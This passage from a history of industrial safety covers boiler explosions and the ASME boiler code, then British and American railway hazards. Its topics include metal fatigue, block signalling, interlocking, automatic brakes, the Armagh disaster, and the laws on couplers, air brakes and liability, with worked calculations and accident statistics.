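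Five boiler experts told the inquest that no known test could find such a crack. Hartford had an interest in that conclusion, and three of the experts worked for insurers, but the other two were state inspectors. Inspectors also had personal reasons to want a better test. American Machinist described an earlier explosion of a well-kept boiler that killed a Hartford inspector less than five minutes after he entered the boiler room. After the Grover inquest, the district attorney said that nobody was criminally responsible and put the moral blame on whoever had devised the lap-joint boiler. If inspectors could not find the defect, makers had to build boilers differently.

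### The ASME boiler code

A second shoe factory explosion followed at Lynn, Massachusetts, in 1906, and the state's governor demanded action. *The True Harnessing of Steam*, a short history by the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME), describes how a five-person Board of Boiler Rules drafted a brief set of rules that limited cast-iron boilers to 25 psi and set requirements for plugs and rivets. Another ASME history dates the resulting Massachusetts law on operating and inspecting boilers to 1909, and an Ohio law to 1911. Despite the rules, a boiler at an ice company near Pittsfield exploded in December 1910 and killed 17 people, according to US Deadly Events' *1910 — Dec 29, Boiler explosion, Morewood Lake Ice Company*.

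These rules were an early design code, which is a detailed technical standard for building and testing a product, often made binding by law. A boiler code fixes the quality and thickness of the plates, the kinds of joint, the safety factor and the pressure test that a new boiler must pass. These requirements depend on one another. Take a boiler the size of Grover's, with a radius of 36 inches and plates 3/8 inch thick. Suppose, for illustration, that the steel breaks at 55,000 psi, that the riveted joint is 80% as strong as solid plate, and that the code requires a safety factor of 5. The highest permitted pressure is then

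55,000 × 0.8 × 0.375 / (36 × 5) ≈ 92 psi

An owner who wants to run a boiler at 100 psi needs thicker plates or a stronger joint. A pressure test then shows whether the finished boiler holds the pressure, and inspectors can later see from a stamp on the metal which rules the maker followed.

A code can also deal with a defect that no inspector can find, by restricting the design that produces it. ASME's code restricted lap joints, and Farm Collector, a magazine for owners of old machinery, attributes this to the slow growth of the cracks. But the joint may not have been the whole problem. Jim Templin, a contributor to the railway preservation forum that reprints The Locomotive's account, argues that the cracks came from punching the rivet holes, which hardened the surrounding metal. An inspector can see what kind of joint a boiler has but can't easily tell how the maker formed the holes.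 If Templin is right, the code worked by restricting a visible feature that tended to accompany the real cause.

Boiler makers could not simply build one standard model and sell it across the country, because each state could set its own requirements and demand its own stamp. In *One Code, One Inspector, One Stamp, One Hundred Years*, Brennan quotes a campaigner for uniform laws who had seen "a boiler with twenty-two stamps".

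Meier, by then ASME's president, proposed a national code in 1911. The code committee included boiler makers, a steel producer, professors and an insurance engineer, and its chairman had served on the Massachusetts board. ASME published the 114-page first edition in 1915, though it was dated 1914. Some manufacturers opposed the code. John C. Parker, a Philadelphia engineer in the boiler trade, accused ASME of trying to sabotage his company.

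ASME could not force anyone to follow its code, so the code became binding only where legislatures adopted it. Eventually 49 of the 50 states adopted at least part of it. In 1919 state inspectors formed the National Board of Boiler and Pressure Vessel Inspectors so that every state would accept the same stamp. By 1924 makers had put the Board's stamp on 20,000 boilers.

### Britain and the United States in 1905

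Earlier counts make Leveson's figures for 1905 (14 deaths in Britain and 383 in the United States) believable but do not confirm them. British deaths had already fallen to between 24 and 37 a year from 1882 to 1885. Hartford counted 259 deaths in the United States in 1880, according to Scientific American's *Steam Boilers Are Exploding Everywhere*.

The two countries may have counted different things. Hartford's 1880 total included locomotives and steamboats, while Bartrip's British series covers only stationary boilers on land. If the 1905 figures followed the same definitions, they exaggerate the difference between the countries. The year was also unusual. The Grover explosion alone killed 58 people, 15% of the American total. According to the National Board, a boiler also exploded on the gunboat USS *Bennington* that July, and the deaths there may also be in the total.

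The largest gap in the comparison is the number of boilers in use. In 1902 the House of Commons ordered a table of boiler casualties that was to include an estimate of this number, according to Hansard, Parliament's official record. The available estimates are for other years: 100,000 to 200,000 in Britain in 1870, and about 100,000 in the United States in 1890, according to ASME.

The United States would have needed 27 times as many boilers as Britain to have the same death rate per boiler. Even if Britain had only 100,000, that means 2.7 million American boilers, and the American total is very unlikely to have grown 27-fold in 15 years. If it grew fivefold, to 500,000, and Britain had 150,000, the rates would be 77 deaths per 100,000 boilers in the United States and 9 in Britain, a ratio of about 8. American boilers were probably several times as dangerous as British ones, but the boiler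 totals are too uncertain to give an exact multiple.

Fitch blamed the American record partly on a national spirit of "hustle" and partly on very fast industrial growth. Meier's figures suggest a more specific reason, that so many American boilers were on farms and in sawmills, far from skilled mechanics. But his comparison has a weakness, because he measured explosions against total steam power. A hundred small farm boilers may produce less power than one large factory, even though each of them could explode.

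### What made factory boilers safer

In Bartrip's account, British deaths began to fall around 1870, twelve years before the Boiler Explosions Act, and bills for compulsory inspection were still failing in the 1880s. This does not fit well with Leveson's view that Britain's death toll was low because the country enforced high standards. Voluntary inspection can't explain the whole fall either, since it reached fewer than a fifth of boilers in 1870.

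Better construction fits the timing more closely. British makers began replacing wrought iron with stronger mild steel in 1865, and in the 1870s they commonly drilled rivet holes and closed the rivets by machine. Bartrip also considers better-trained workers, improved medical care and an 1880 law that made it easier for injured workers to claim from employers, but doesn't estimate how much each contributed.

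American makers were also using steel before 1900, yet the number of deaths was higher in 1905 than in 1880. Because the number of boilers was growing quickly, the death rate may still have fallen. There is some evidence from steamboats that compulsory inspection reduced deaths beyond what better materials did. Meier calculated that accidents on inspected steamboats killed one person for every 138,700 passengers carried in 1858–60, and one for every 2.3 million in the decade ending in 1888. Much of this 17-fold improvement came after the 1871 Act. But Meier was campaigning for inspection laws, his figures include deaths from causes other than boilers, and there is no comparable rate for boilers on land.

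Welding came too late to explain any of these changes. American makers produced the first welded power-boiler drums in the 1930s, when they also began to X-ray the welds. Welding replaced riveted seams, and X-rays let inspectors see inside a joint, which they could not do at Brockton.

Electricity also came late. Fitch wrote around 1916 that it had not yet seriously affected boiler insurance. Later, factories that bought power from a central station could do without a steam engine, so deaths could fall even if the remaining boilers were no safer. The American record after 1905 is therefore hard to interpret without a death rate per boiler. ASME calls the safety record of equipment built to its code "outstanding", but gives no rate. ACHR News' *Maintaining Boilers for Safety* reports more than 21,000 American accidents since 1990, but that total includes pressure vessels as well as boilers,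 so it can't be compared with the old counts of explosions.

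## Railways in Britain and Europe: broken axles, signals and brakes

Steam railways added new hazards to those of the boiler. A train cannot steer around an obstacle, needs a long distance to stop and shares its track with other trains. The Liverpool and Manchester Railway opened on 15 September 1830, and that day a locomotive fatally injured the politician William Huskisson. Over the next eleven years, no train accident killed large numbers of passengers. In *Notes on Railroad Accidents* (1879), Charles Francis Adams, a Massachusetts railroad commissioner who had investigated several disasters, attributed this to solid construction, light traffic and luck. He noted that in 1836 a train on the Liverpool and Manchester line rolled down a 20-foot embankment with its passengers locked inside, and nobody died.

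Britain began supervising railways much earlier than factory boilers. The *Railway Regulation Act 1840* allowed the Board of Trade to demand reports from railway companies. The Board soon had its own inspectors, most of them army engineers, who examined new lines before they opened, investigated accidents and published their findings. They could delay the opening of an unsafe line, but they had little power to change how a company ran an existing one.

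### Broken axles and metal fatigue

On 8 May 1842 a crowded train was taking people back to Paris from a royal celebration at Versailles when an axle broke on the first of its two engines. That engine dropped to the ground and stopped. The second ran onto it, and three carriages piled up on the burning coals from both fireboxes. Staff had locked the carriage doors, as was then normal. Adams gives 52 or 53 deaths, but other estimates go as high as 200, because the fire left many remains that nobody could identify or separate. Afterwards, French railways stopped locking passengers in.

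Axles like this one puzzled engineers because they worked for months or years and then snapped under an ordinary load, without bending first. Many engineers believed that vibration slowly turned fibrous iron into brittle crystals, since the broken surfaces looked grainy. In 1843 the Scottish engineer William Rankine offered a better explanation. He found that the fractures had started at the surface, at the sharp corner where an axle narrows to fit its bearing, and had worked inwards until the remaining core was too small to carry the load. He recommended replacing the sharp corner with a curve.

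Metal fatigue is the growth of cracks under repeated loads that are each too small to break the part. Axles are especially exposed to it because the weight of the carriage bends them slightly, stretching the metal on one side and squeezing it on the other. After half a turn the two sides have changed places, so every point on the surface goes through a full cycle of stress with each turn of the wheel. A wheel 3 feet across turns about 560 times in a mile, so an axle that runs 20,000 miles a year goes through some 11 million cycles in that year.

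August Wöhler, an engineer on a Prussian railway, measured how far axles bent in service. During the 1850s and 1860s he built machines that repeatedly turned or flexed loaded samples, and he counted the cycles until they broke. Samples broke under repeated stresses well below what they could bear once. The lower the stress, the more cycles they survived, and below a certain level they still had not broken when he ended the test.

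Engineers now plot such results as a curve of stress against the number of cycles survived, called an S–N curve or Wöhler curve. On its sloping part, the number of cycles N that a part survives at stress S is roughly

N = N₁ × (S₁/S)^k

where N₁ is the number it survives at some reference stress S₁, and k depends on the material and shape. Suppose that an axle would break at 50,000 psi if loaded once, that it survives 10 million cycles at 20,000 psi, and that k is 8.

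| Stress in service (psi) | Cycles survived | Miles before breaking |
|---|---|---|
| 24,000 | 2.3 million | 4,200 |
| 20,000 | 10 million | 18,000 |
| 16,000 | 60 million | 106,000 |

Cutting the stress by a fifth makes the axle last six times as long. The table also shows why a part could pass a static test, in which engineers load it once, and still break later. At a working stress of 20,000 psi, this axle has a safety factor of 2.5, so it would easily pass a static test at double its working load, but it would break after 18,000 miles.

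A good service record would not have given much warning either. The rule of three does not hold for a cracked axle, because the axle becomes more likely to break with each mile, even if it has not failed so far.

Designers could use Wöhler's results to keep stresses below the level at which cracks grow, but breakages continued for decades. In 1870 an axle broke on a goods wagon near Newark, in the English Midlands. The wagon blocked the neighbouring track, an excursion train hit it, and 18 people died. Another axle failure killed 24 people near Penistone in 1884. British railways recorded 1,238 broken tyres (the metal rims of the wheels) in 1880. Such fractures later became less common, but hidden flaws remained a danger. In 1924 a locomotive tyre that had run for more than 100,000 miles broke at Lytham because of a cavity left when the steel was cast. The derailment killed 15 people.

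### From time intervals to the block system

Early railways kept trains apart by time. Staff held each train for a set number of minutes after the previous one had left. Two trains that start ten minutes apart and travel at 30 mph are five miles apart, but if the first breaks down, the second reaches it ten minutes later. Only an alert driver, or a guard who has run back with a flag, can then prevent a collision.

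The block system separates trains by distance. The company divides the line into sections, and a signalman lets a train into a section only after the next signalman has telegraphed that the previous train has left it. If a train breaks down, the signalman keeps the trains behind it out of its section until it has left.

The system still depended on clear messages, as a collision in the Clayton Tunnel near Brighton showed on 25 August 1861. (Adams calls it the Croydon Tunnel.) Three trains left Brighton within seven minutes. Signalmen at each end of the tunnel used a telegraph to allow only one train inside at a time. The first train should have automatically turned a signal to danger as it passed, but the signal stayed at clear, and the second train followed the first into the tunnel. The second driver glimpsed the signalman's red flag, stopped inside the tunnel and began to back out.

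Meanwhile the signalman had telegraphed "train in" for the second train. His colleague at the far end thought he was repeating the message about the first, and answered "train out". The signalman took this to mean that the second train had left, and sent in the third. The collision killed 23 people and injured 176. A signal had failed showing "clear" instead of "danger", and the men could not tell from the telegraph code which train a message was about.

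Companies had a commercial reason to adopt the block system, because it let them run more trains on the same track. Adams thought that without it, the busiest English lines would have had to build extra tracks years earlier. He claimed that English railways used it to move fourteen trains safely in conditions where a Massachusetts superintendent who distrusted the system moved one. On a quiet line, however, the system mainly meant paying more signalmen. In 1889, the Great Northern Railway of Ireland used it on only 23 of its 518 miles of line, according to a parliamentary answer in Hansard.

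### Interlocking

At a junction, a signalman could set the points (the movable rails that direct a train onto one track or another) for one route and then show a clear signal for a different one. From the 1840s, companies began bringing the levers together in one place under one man, which made such mistakes less likely but did not rule them out. Interlocking, which engineers had developed to a useful standard by about 1856, prevented them mechanically. When the signalman pulled a lever, sliding bars beneath the levers locked any others that would conflict with it.

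Adams cites the engineer Barry's example of a simple junction where a double-track branch joins a double-track main line. The junction has two levers for points and four for signals. Each lever has two positions, so there are 2⁶ = 64 possible combinations, of which only 13 are safe. At London's Cannon Street station, which had nearly 70 levers, the machinery allowed the 808 safe combinations and blocked all the others.

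Interlocking at first created a new hazard. The levers rubbed against the locks and wore them down, and the points then did not always move fully into place. Makers solved this by connecting the locks to the catch on each lever's handle. A signalman who reached for the wrong lever could not release its catch, so he could not start to move it.

The accident figures are consistent with interlocking having a large benefit. Adams counted nine accidents in Britain from 1870 to 1878 where two railways crossed on the level, and 104 collisions at such crossings in the United States from 1873 to 1878. But American railways were more extensive and had many more of these crossings, so interlocking does not explain all of the difference.

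### Abbots Ripton and signals that rest at danger

On 21 January 1876, during a snowstorm, a Great Northern Railway coal train was moving into a siding at Abbots Ripton, north of London, to let a Scottish express pass. The signalmen had tried to set their signals to danger, but snow and ice had jammed the arms and weighed down the wires that worked them. The arms stayed at clear, and the express ran into the coal train. Some minutes later an express from the other direction hit the wreckage. Thirteen people died in the two collisions.

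The signalmen were using the block system, but the company normally left its signals at clear and moved them to danger only when it needed to stop a train. A signal that froze in its usual position was therefore likely to indicate that the line was free. After the accident, British railways made danger the normal position and cleared a signal only for a particular train. They also redesigned the arms so that snow was less likely to hold them down.

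This made the signals fail-safe, meaning that a likely fault leaves the system in a harmless state. A signal that freezes at danger delays a train, which reveals the fault, while one that freezes at clear may go unnoticed until a train needs to stop. For Adams, the "one essential thing" in any block system was that the signal should rest at danger if there was a fault or a doubt.

Some railway managers objected that safety devices would make their staff careless. Henry Tyler, the Board of Trade's chief railway inspector, replied, based on accident reports, that serious mistakes were most common where men lacked proper equipment and had become used to taking risks to get their work done. British companies had even left locomotive crews without shelter from the weather because they thought comfort would send them to sleep. Adams writes that the crews drank alcohol to fortify themselves, and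 that companies had to check they were sober before they started work.

### Simple and automatic brakes

For decades the crew stopped a train with hand brakes on the engine and on a few of the vehicles. A continuous brake works on the whole train from one control. In the 1870s a royal commission on accidents tested eight kinds in about seventy runs. With constant braking, the distance needed to stop is

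d = v² / 2a

where v is the speed and a is the rate of slowing, so doubling the speed quadruples the distance. The commission concluded that a train at 50 mph should be able to stop within 275 yards, and one at 60 mph within 400. With only hand brakes, trains in the tests averaged 1,120 yards from 47 mph, more than four times as far as they would have needed under the new standard.

There were two kinds of continuous brake, and they responded in opposite ways if the pipe running along the train came apart. In a simple vacuum brake, the engine applied the brakes by sucking air out of the pipe. If the pipe came apart, air rushed in and the brakes released. In an automatic brake, the vacuum or compressed air in the pipe held the brakes off, so if the pipe came apart, the brakes on every vehicle went on. The American inventor George Westinghouse made his air brake automatic in 1872.

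The Board of Trade sent companies a circular on 30 August 1877 setting out five conditions for a good brake, one of which was that it should apply itself after an accident. Many companies still chose brakes that did not meet them, for several reasons:

- The simple vacuum brake was cheaper to buy and easier to understand.
- Some railway officials had a financial interest in a rival design. The London and North Western Railway's locomotive superintendent part-owned a brake that failed the Board's conditions, and by June 1879 the company had fitted it to 2,052 carriages.
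- No company wanted to give up its own system, and carriages with different brakes could not work together. A mixed train had to fall back on hand brakes.
- Managers feared that automatic brakes would stop trains for no good reason.

The fear of unwanted stops had some basis, but the problem was small. The North Eastern Railway had eight in 138,000 miles during the second half of 1878, or about one every 17,000 miles, and each lasted only a few minutes. But a brake that fails by stopping the train is safe only if something else keeps the next train away. In December 1878 an automatic brake halted a train in fog near Wemyss Bay junction in Scotland. A signalman broke the block rules and let another train into the section, and the collision slightly injured about thirteen passengers.

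Adams dismissed the idea that good signals breed carelessness, but he made a similar argument against simple brakes. He thought that because they worked almost every time, they gave crews a "fatal confidence" that would eventually lead to disaster. The two positions are compatible because relying on a device is much less dangerous when its failures stop the train than when they leave it without brakes.

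### The Armagh disaster

On 12 June 1889 an excursion train left Armagh, in the north of Ireland, with about 940 people on board, many of them Sunday school children. It had 15 vehicles and a simple vacuum brake. It stalled about 200 yards from the top of a long climb, most of which had a gradient of 1 in 75. The general manager's chief clerk, who was in charge, decided to take the train forward in two parts.

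The Board of Trade's *Armagh Train Disaster on 12th June 1889* records that the crew separated the train behind the fifth vehicle. Uncoupling the brake pipe released the vacuum brake on the rear ten vehicles. That left only the hand brake in the last vehicle, and some stones the guards had put under a few wheels, to hold them. As the driver tried to start, the front part rolled back a foot or so and bumped the rear part. The wheels rode over the stones, and the ten vehicles began to run back down the hill.

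The runaway vehicles rolled for a mile and a half down a slope of 1 in 75, a drop of about 106 feet. Without friction they would have reached about 56 mph, and the inspector, Major-General Hutchinson, estimated their actual speed at 40 mph. The line still kept trains apart by time, so staff at Armagh had sent off the next train some 20 minutes after the excursion. Its driver saw the vehicles coming and had slowed to about 5 mph when they hit it. Eighty people died and 260 were injured.

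The crew had broken several rules. Hutchinson's later trial also showed that the hand brake could have held the ten vehicles if fully applied, so either the guard had not done this or passengers riding in his compartment had interfered with the brake. Even so, an automatic brake would have held the rear vehicles, and Hutchinson concluded that it would almost certainly have prevented the disaster. He had made the same point to the same company eleven years earlier, after a collision between two parts of a divided train. The company had replied that it was using the simple brake only as an experiment.

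### The Regulation of Railways Act 1889

Before Armagh, the Board of Trade could publish its advice, but the minister, Michael Hicks Beach, told Parliament in 1888 (Hansard) that it had no power to make companies adopt a particular brake. One inspector complained in 1880 that the Board had been pointing out the need for more braking power for over 20 years.

The *Regulation of Railways Act 1889* became law on 30 August, 79 days after the disaster and exactly twelve years after the brake circular. It allowed the Board of Trade to order a company to adopt the block system on passenger lines, interlock points and signals, and use continuous automatic brakes on passenger trains. If a company disobeyed, the Board could ask the Railway and Canal Commission to enforce the order. To pay for the work, companies could issue new debt that ranked equal to or ahead of their existing debt. The Act also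 required companies to report when staff responsible for safety worked excessively long hours.

The brake rules described what a brake had to do and left companies to choose the design. A brake had to act instantly, apply itself if its action along the train was interrupted, work on every vehicle, be in daily use, and be durable and easy to maintain. Leaving the design to companies partly met an objection from the Liberal MP John Brunner, who argued in a debate reported in Hansard that passengers would be safer if officials left the choice of equipment to the people who understood it best. The British rules allowed any design that met the requirements, unlike the American rule that steamboats use fusible alloys. According to Hansard, Lord Balfour told the House of Lords that several brakes already in regular use met them.

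Many companies fitted continuous brakes before the law required them to. At the end of 1878, about a fifth of British passenger carriages had a continuous brake of any kind. By June 1889, according to figures Hicks Beach accepted in Hansard, 82% of English stock had one, and 60% met the Board's conditions. The companies acted under pressure from inspectors' reports, published returns and the threat of legislation. This pressure worked less well in Scotland, where 40% of vehicles had no continuous brake, and in Ireland, where only one engine and six vehicles had a compliant automatic one. The law mattered most for companies like the one at Armagh, which had ignored advice for years.

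Even then, compliance took time. According to Hansard, the Board had still not issued its brake order to the Armagh company in August 1890, although the company had promised to comply. The historian Jack Simmons judged that serious accidents caused by inadequate braking ceased in Britain once companies had carried out the Act. But the Act could not have prevented every kind of accident. Hicks Beach linked at most eight of 24 head-on or siding collisions in 1888 to faults or gaps in block working, interlocking or brakes.

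### Adams's death rates and the season tickets

Adams calculated that train accidents killed about one passenger for every 14.5 million journeys in Britain from 1870 to 1877, and one for every 13 million in Massachusetts from 1872 to 1879. He counted only passengers who died from causes beyond their control.

Adams had to correct the number of journeys to make the rates comparable. Massachusetts counted an annual season ticket as 626 journeys, while the British returns left out season-ticket journeys. Britain reported 565 million journeys in 1878 and had more than 418,000 season-ticket holders. If they had all held annual tickets and travelled as often as Massachusetts assumed, they would have added 261 million journeys, or 46%. Many tickets covered shorter periods, so Adams added 19% instead. The table applies each assumption to the British deaths of 1870–77.

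| How season-ticket journeys are counted | Journeys per passenger death in Britain |
|---|---|
| Left out | 12.2 million |
| 19% added (Adams's choice) | 14.5 million |
| 46% added | 17.8 million |

Britain looks slightly more dangerous than Massachusetts before the correction and slightly safer after it. The correction changes only the estimate of exposure, and the deaths are the same in each row.

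The Massachusetts rate is also less certain because it rests on very few accidents. One crash at Wollaston in October 1878 caused nearly all of the 21 deaths. In the seven years before it, railways in the state had killed two passengers in about 240 million journeys, or one per 120 million. Starting the count a year earlier would include the Revere disaster of 1871 and make the rate about twenty times higher, at one per 6 million or so.

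A rate per journey can also hide how the risk builds up for people who travel often. In an 1879 debate recorded in Hansard, an MP pointed out that casualties were few compared with some 600 million journeys a year, but that a fairly small group of regular travellers made many of those journeys. At Adams's British rate, someone who made 626 journeys a year for 40 years would have had about a 1 in 580 chance of dying in a train accident.

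British railways had become safer well before the 1889 Act. Adams reports that the passenger death rate in 1847–49 was five times the rate in 1878. Because 1878 was an unusually safe year, the 1870–77 average is a fairer comparison, and it gives a fall of about 60%. The true fall was probably larger if season tickets had become more common, because the later returns would then have missed more journeys and overstated the death rate by more.

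Passengers in train accidents were a small share of the people killed on railways. Railways in Massachusetts killed 1,008 people in the seven years to September 1878, including 494 trespassers on the tracks, 293 railway employees and 98 people at road crossings. Only two were passengers who died from causes beyond their control. British railways killed 9,113 people from 1871 to 1878, an average of more than 1,100 a year, while train accidents in 1878 killed about 24 passengers.

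The 1889 Act did little for most of these other people. Hicks Beach's first bill had also covered safer couplings, to protect men from being crushed while joining wagons, and bridges to replace some level crossings. He withdrew it after what he called "very large and persistent opposition", according to Hansard. One MP blamed private wagon owners for the resistance to the coupling clause. The bill that passed kept the measures that Hicks Beach expected to meet no objection, and its brake rules covered only passenger trains.

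## American railroads: couplers, air brakes and the cost of a death

American railroads used much the same technology as British ones but killed their workers about twice as often. According to Mark Aldrich's *History of Workplace Safety in the United States* (2001), accidents killed 2.67 of every thousand American railroad workers in 1889, against 1.14 in Britain. Trainmen, the men who ran the trains, faced the most danger. Their death rate in America was 8.52 per thousand, double the British rate for guards, brakemen and shunters. At that rate, a man who worked on trains for 20 years had about a 1 in 6 chance of dying on the job.

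### Long lines, freight and cheap accidents

Aldrich traces the difference to geography and law. American railroads crossed long distances between small populations, so traffic was light and companies spent as little as they could on each mile of line. They built poor track and used few signals, which led to many derailments and collisions. Savage (1998), in *The Economics of Railroad Safety*, adds that many companies had too little capital and built hurriedly to collect land grants. Before the telegraph, staff sent trains out by timetable alone, which had the same weakness as the time intervals on early British lines. Some companies did without the telegraph even after it became available, and head-on collisions persisted into the 1880s.

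The sparse population also meant that American railroads carried mainly freight. Freight trains were more dangerous to work on than passenger trains, because crews coupled the cars by hand and climbed on top of them to work the brakes.

Accidents cost the companies little. An injured worker could sue, but courts usually rejected his claim if he had knowingly accepted the risk, if a fellow employee had caused the accident, or if he was partly at fault. Surveys of American workers in general from about 1900 found that only about half the families of men killed at work received anything. The average payment was about half a year's pay.

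### Coupling by hand and braking from the roof

Most freight cars had link-and-pin couplers. To join two cars, a man stood between them as one rolled towards the other, guided an iron link into a socket on the approaching car and dropped a pin through it. If he was slow, the cars could crush his hand or his body. Couplers differed from car to car, and few cars had handholds. *The Federal Railroad Safety Program* (McDonald, 1993), an official history, reports that railroad men judged a brakeman's experience by how many fingers he had lost. Makers of artificial limbs aimed advertisements at railroad men.

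Eli Janney's automatic coupler put a hinged iron hook, shaped like a half-closed hand, on the end of each car. When two cars met, the hooks closed around each other and locked. A worker beside the track could release them with a lever, so he did not have to stand between moving cars to join or separate them.

To slow a freight train, brakemen walked along the roofs of the moving cars and turned a hand brake on each one. Some fell, and others hit bridges or other obstructions above the track. George Westinghouse's automatic air brake, which nearly all American passenger trains used by the late 1880s, let the driver brake every car from the engine. *Air Brakes for Freight Trains* (Usselman, 1984) describes how it worked. A pipe of compressed air ran the length of the train, and each car had its own air reservoir, connected to a brake cylinder by a "triple valve". When the driver let air out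 of the pipe, the drop in pressure opened the valves, and air from the reservoirs pushed the brakes on.

### Why freight trains got air brakes late

In 1889, twenty years after Westinghouse patented his first air brake, 92% of American passenger cars had automatic air brakes, but fewer than 8% of freight cars did. According to Linda Hall Library's *The Transcontinental Railroad*, railroad officials at first doubted that air could stop a train, but long before 1889, passenger service had shown that it could.

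Usselman's main explanation is that freight cars travelled from one company's line to another's. The country had over a million of them, compared with about 26,000 passenger cars. A car without an air pipe cut off the air to every car behind it. If 80% of cars had the pipe and crews put trains together at random, the chance that the first ten cars all had it would be 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. Crews could move the equipped cars to the front, but this took time. A company that paid for brakes therefore got little benefit until other companies paid too.

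Several western railroads adopted air brakes early. They had mountain routes, where good brakes mattered more, and common ownership made it easier for them to act together. A historical note from Stanford University reports that 75 to 80% of the Northern Pacific's freight cars had air brakes by 1891, before any federal law required them.

The brake also worked badly on long trains. Air escaped only at the front of the pipe, so the front cars began to slow well before the rear ones, which then ran into them violently. The Master Car Builders' Association tested brakes for freight trains in the Burlington trials of 1886 and 1887. Westinghouse then enlarged the pipe and changed the triple valve so that each car released air from its own section of the pipe. In an emergency, the brakes now came on almost at once along the whole train.

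Schwantes's *Knowledge Generation, Managerial Reform, and Self-Regulation in the Nineteenth-Century American Railroad Industry* reports that most of the industry's earlier voluntary associations published reports and then faded away without carrying out real reform. The Master Car Builders did better. Savage reports that railroads in their car-exchange agreement had to use the Janney coupler from 1887 and the Westinghouse brake from 1888. These rules came five or six years before the federal law, but the 8% figure for 1889 shows that agreeing on a standard did not quickly put brakes on a million cars.

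### The Safety Appliance Act of 1893

Adams wrote in 1879 that people tolerate a great loss of life when the deaths are "customary" and mostly out of sight. He thought railroad disasters were an exception, because each one led to improvements. Brakemen's deaths fit his general rule better, because coupling accidents and falls usually killed one man at a time.

The Interstate Commerce Commission (ICC), which Congress had created in 1887 to regulate the railroad business, published its first accident statistics in 1889 and 1890. Aldrich credits them with showing conclusively how dangerous it was to couple and ride on freight cars. The unions supported a safety law. Railroads generally opposed one because of the cost, although some preferred a single federal standard to conflicting state laws.

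President Benjamin Harrison signed the Safety Appliance Act on 2 March 1893. From January 1898, it required trains in interstate traffic to have enough cars with power brakes for the driver to control the train without brakemen using hand brakes. Cars also needed couplers that joined on impact and that workers could release without going between the cars. The fine was $100 for each violation. The Act also made some accidents more expensive for railroads, because a worker hurt by illegal equipment no longer forfeited his claim by staying in a job he knew was dangerous.

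The ICC extended the deadline to August 1900, after many railroads complained that the depression of the mid-1890s had left them unable to buy brakes. Lawyers, Guns & Money's *This Day in Labor History* (2022) cites the long delay as evidence of the industry's power. It also states that European nations had required both devices years earlier, but this is wrong for Britain. The British brake rules of 1889 covered only passenger trains, and the government had dropped its clause on couplings.

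### Deaths before and after the Act

Aldrich's table gives yearly deaths per thousand trainmen. The "other causes" row is the American total minus coupling and braking deaths.

| | 1889 | 1895 | 1901 |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States: coupling | 1.73 | 1.20 | 0.78 |
| United States: braking | 3.25 | 2.44 | 2.03 |
| United States: other causes | 3.54 | 2.81 | 4.54 |
| United States: all causes | 8.52 | 6.45 | 7.35 |
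| Britain: coupling | 0.94 | 0.83 | 0.74 |
| Britain: all causes | 4.26 | 3.22 | 2.21 |

Coupling deaths fell by 55% and braking deaths by 38%, but the American total fell by only 14%. By 1901 coupling was almost as safe in the United States as in Britain, but the overall American death rate had gone from twice the British rate to more than three times that rate.

The total fell so little because other kinds of death became more common. Between 1895 and 1901, coupling and braking deaths together fell by 0.83 per thousand, and deaths from other causes rose by 1.73. *Safety Appliances in Coupling Cars*, a newspaper report of ICC figures up to 1908, describes the same pattern. The rise was probably partly because 1895 was a year of depression. By 1901 the railroads employed a third more trainmen, many of them presumably new to the work, and the usual training was to watch a task, do it and teach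 it to someone else. More trains on lines with few signals also meant more chances of a collision. The air brakes may have added to the danger if companies used them to run faster or heavier trains.

In Britain, deaths from causes other than coupling fell by more than half. The 1889 law had made companies improve signals on passenger lines, which would also have protected crews. The figures don't show how much of the fall came from better signals.

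Aldrich's coupling death rate for 1889 probably belongs to 1893. McDonald counted 310 coupling deaths among 179,636 trainmen in 1893, which gives the same rate, 1.73 per thousand, and his counts for 1895 and 1901 match Aldrich's rates for those years. Aldrich's braking death rate for 1889 has the same unexplained footnote mark as the coupling rate, so it may be misdated too. The comparison between 1895 and 1901 is safer.

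McDonald's yearly counts also help to show what the law achieved. These are the casualties from coupling and uncoupling in selected years:

| Year | Killed | Injured | Killed per thousand trainmen | Injured per thousand trainmen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1893 | 310 | 8,753 | 1.73 | 48.7 |
| 1894 | 181 | 5,539 | 1.13 | 34.6 |
| 1899 | 180 | 5,055 | 1.01 | 28.3 |
| 1901 | 163 | 2,377 | 0.78 | 11.4 |
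| 1908 | 198 | 3,116 | 0.70 | 11.1 |

The largest fall in deaths came between 1893 and 1894, years before the deadline and while the railroads were employing fewer trainmen, so the law can hardly have caused most of it. But injuries per trainman fell by 60% between 1899 and 1901, just as the deadline passed and while employment was growing. Better reporting can't explain this, because it would have raised the count. The deadline probably made the slower companies finish installing the required equipment.

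McDonald credits the safety laws with a "rapid and dramatic" effect. Aldrich gives them a smaller part, arguing that railroads began fitting the new brakes and couplers after 1888 because they raised productivity as well as safety, and that the ICC's statistics and the law then sped up their adoption. The economist Albert Fishlow suggested that the railroads had been right to delay, since air brakes raised productivity much less than improvements such as steel rails. Usselman replies that managers at the time did not know this. Letters in the files of the Chicago, Burlington and Quincy Railroad show its managers arguing about whether faster freight trains would be worth the cost.

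Usselman's history suggests that profit and law worked together. Brakes and couplers could benefit the whole industry, but each company's return depended on what the others did. A law that set one deadline for every company removed much of that uncertainty. The law probably worked as well as it did because the industry had already chosen a coupler and fixed the brake's main technical fault.

### The 1907 peak and the price of a death

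Railroads killed nearly 12,000 people in 1907 and were the country's largest cause of violent death, according to Aldrich's *Death Rode the Rails* (2010). McDonald lists 4,534 employees and 610 passengers among the dead that year. More than half of the dead were therefore neither, and most of these were probably walking on the tracks or using road crossings. McChord, an ICC commissioner, counted 188,037 deaths in the first 24 years of the commission's statistics.

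The railroads employed about 1,672,000 people in 1907, according to *Historical Industry and Safety Overview* (1978), by Congress's Office of Technology Assessment. With McDonald's count of deaths, that gives 2.7 deaths per thousand employees, the same as in 1889. (The Overview's lower count of 4,218 gives 2.5.) The Safety Appliance Act had made two tasks much safer, but railroad work as a whole was about as deadly as before.

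In 1908 Congress passed the Federal Employers' Liability Act, which sharply limited the defences that railroads could use when injured workers or their families sued. By Aldrich's estimate, a worker's death had previously cost a railroad perhaps $200 and now cost $2,000. The same reasoning that applied to boiler insurers shows why this mattered. Take a railroad with 10,000 trainmen and the 1901 death rate, and suppose that a safety programme costing $10,000 a year would prevent a fifth of the deaths, or about 15. At $200 a death, the programme saves the company about $3,000 a year and loses money. At $2,000 a death, it saves about $30,000. (This leaves out injuries, damaged equipment and delays, which also cost money.)

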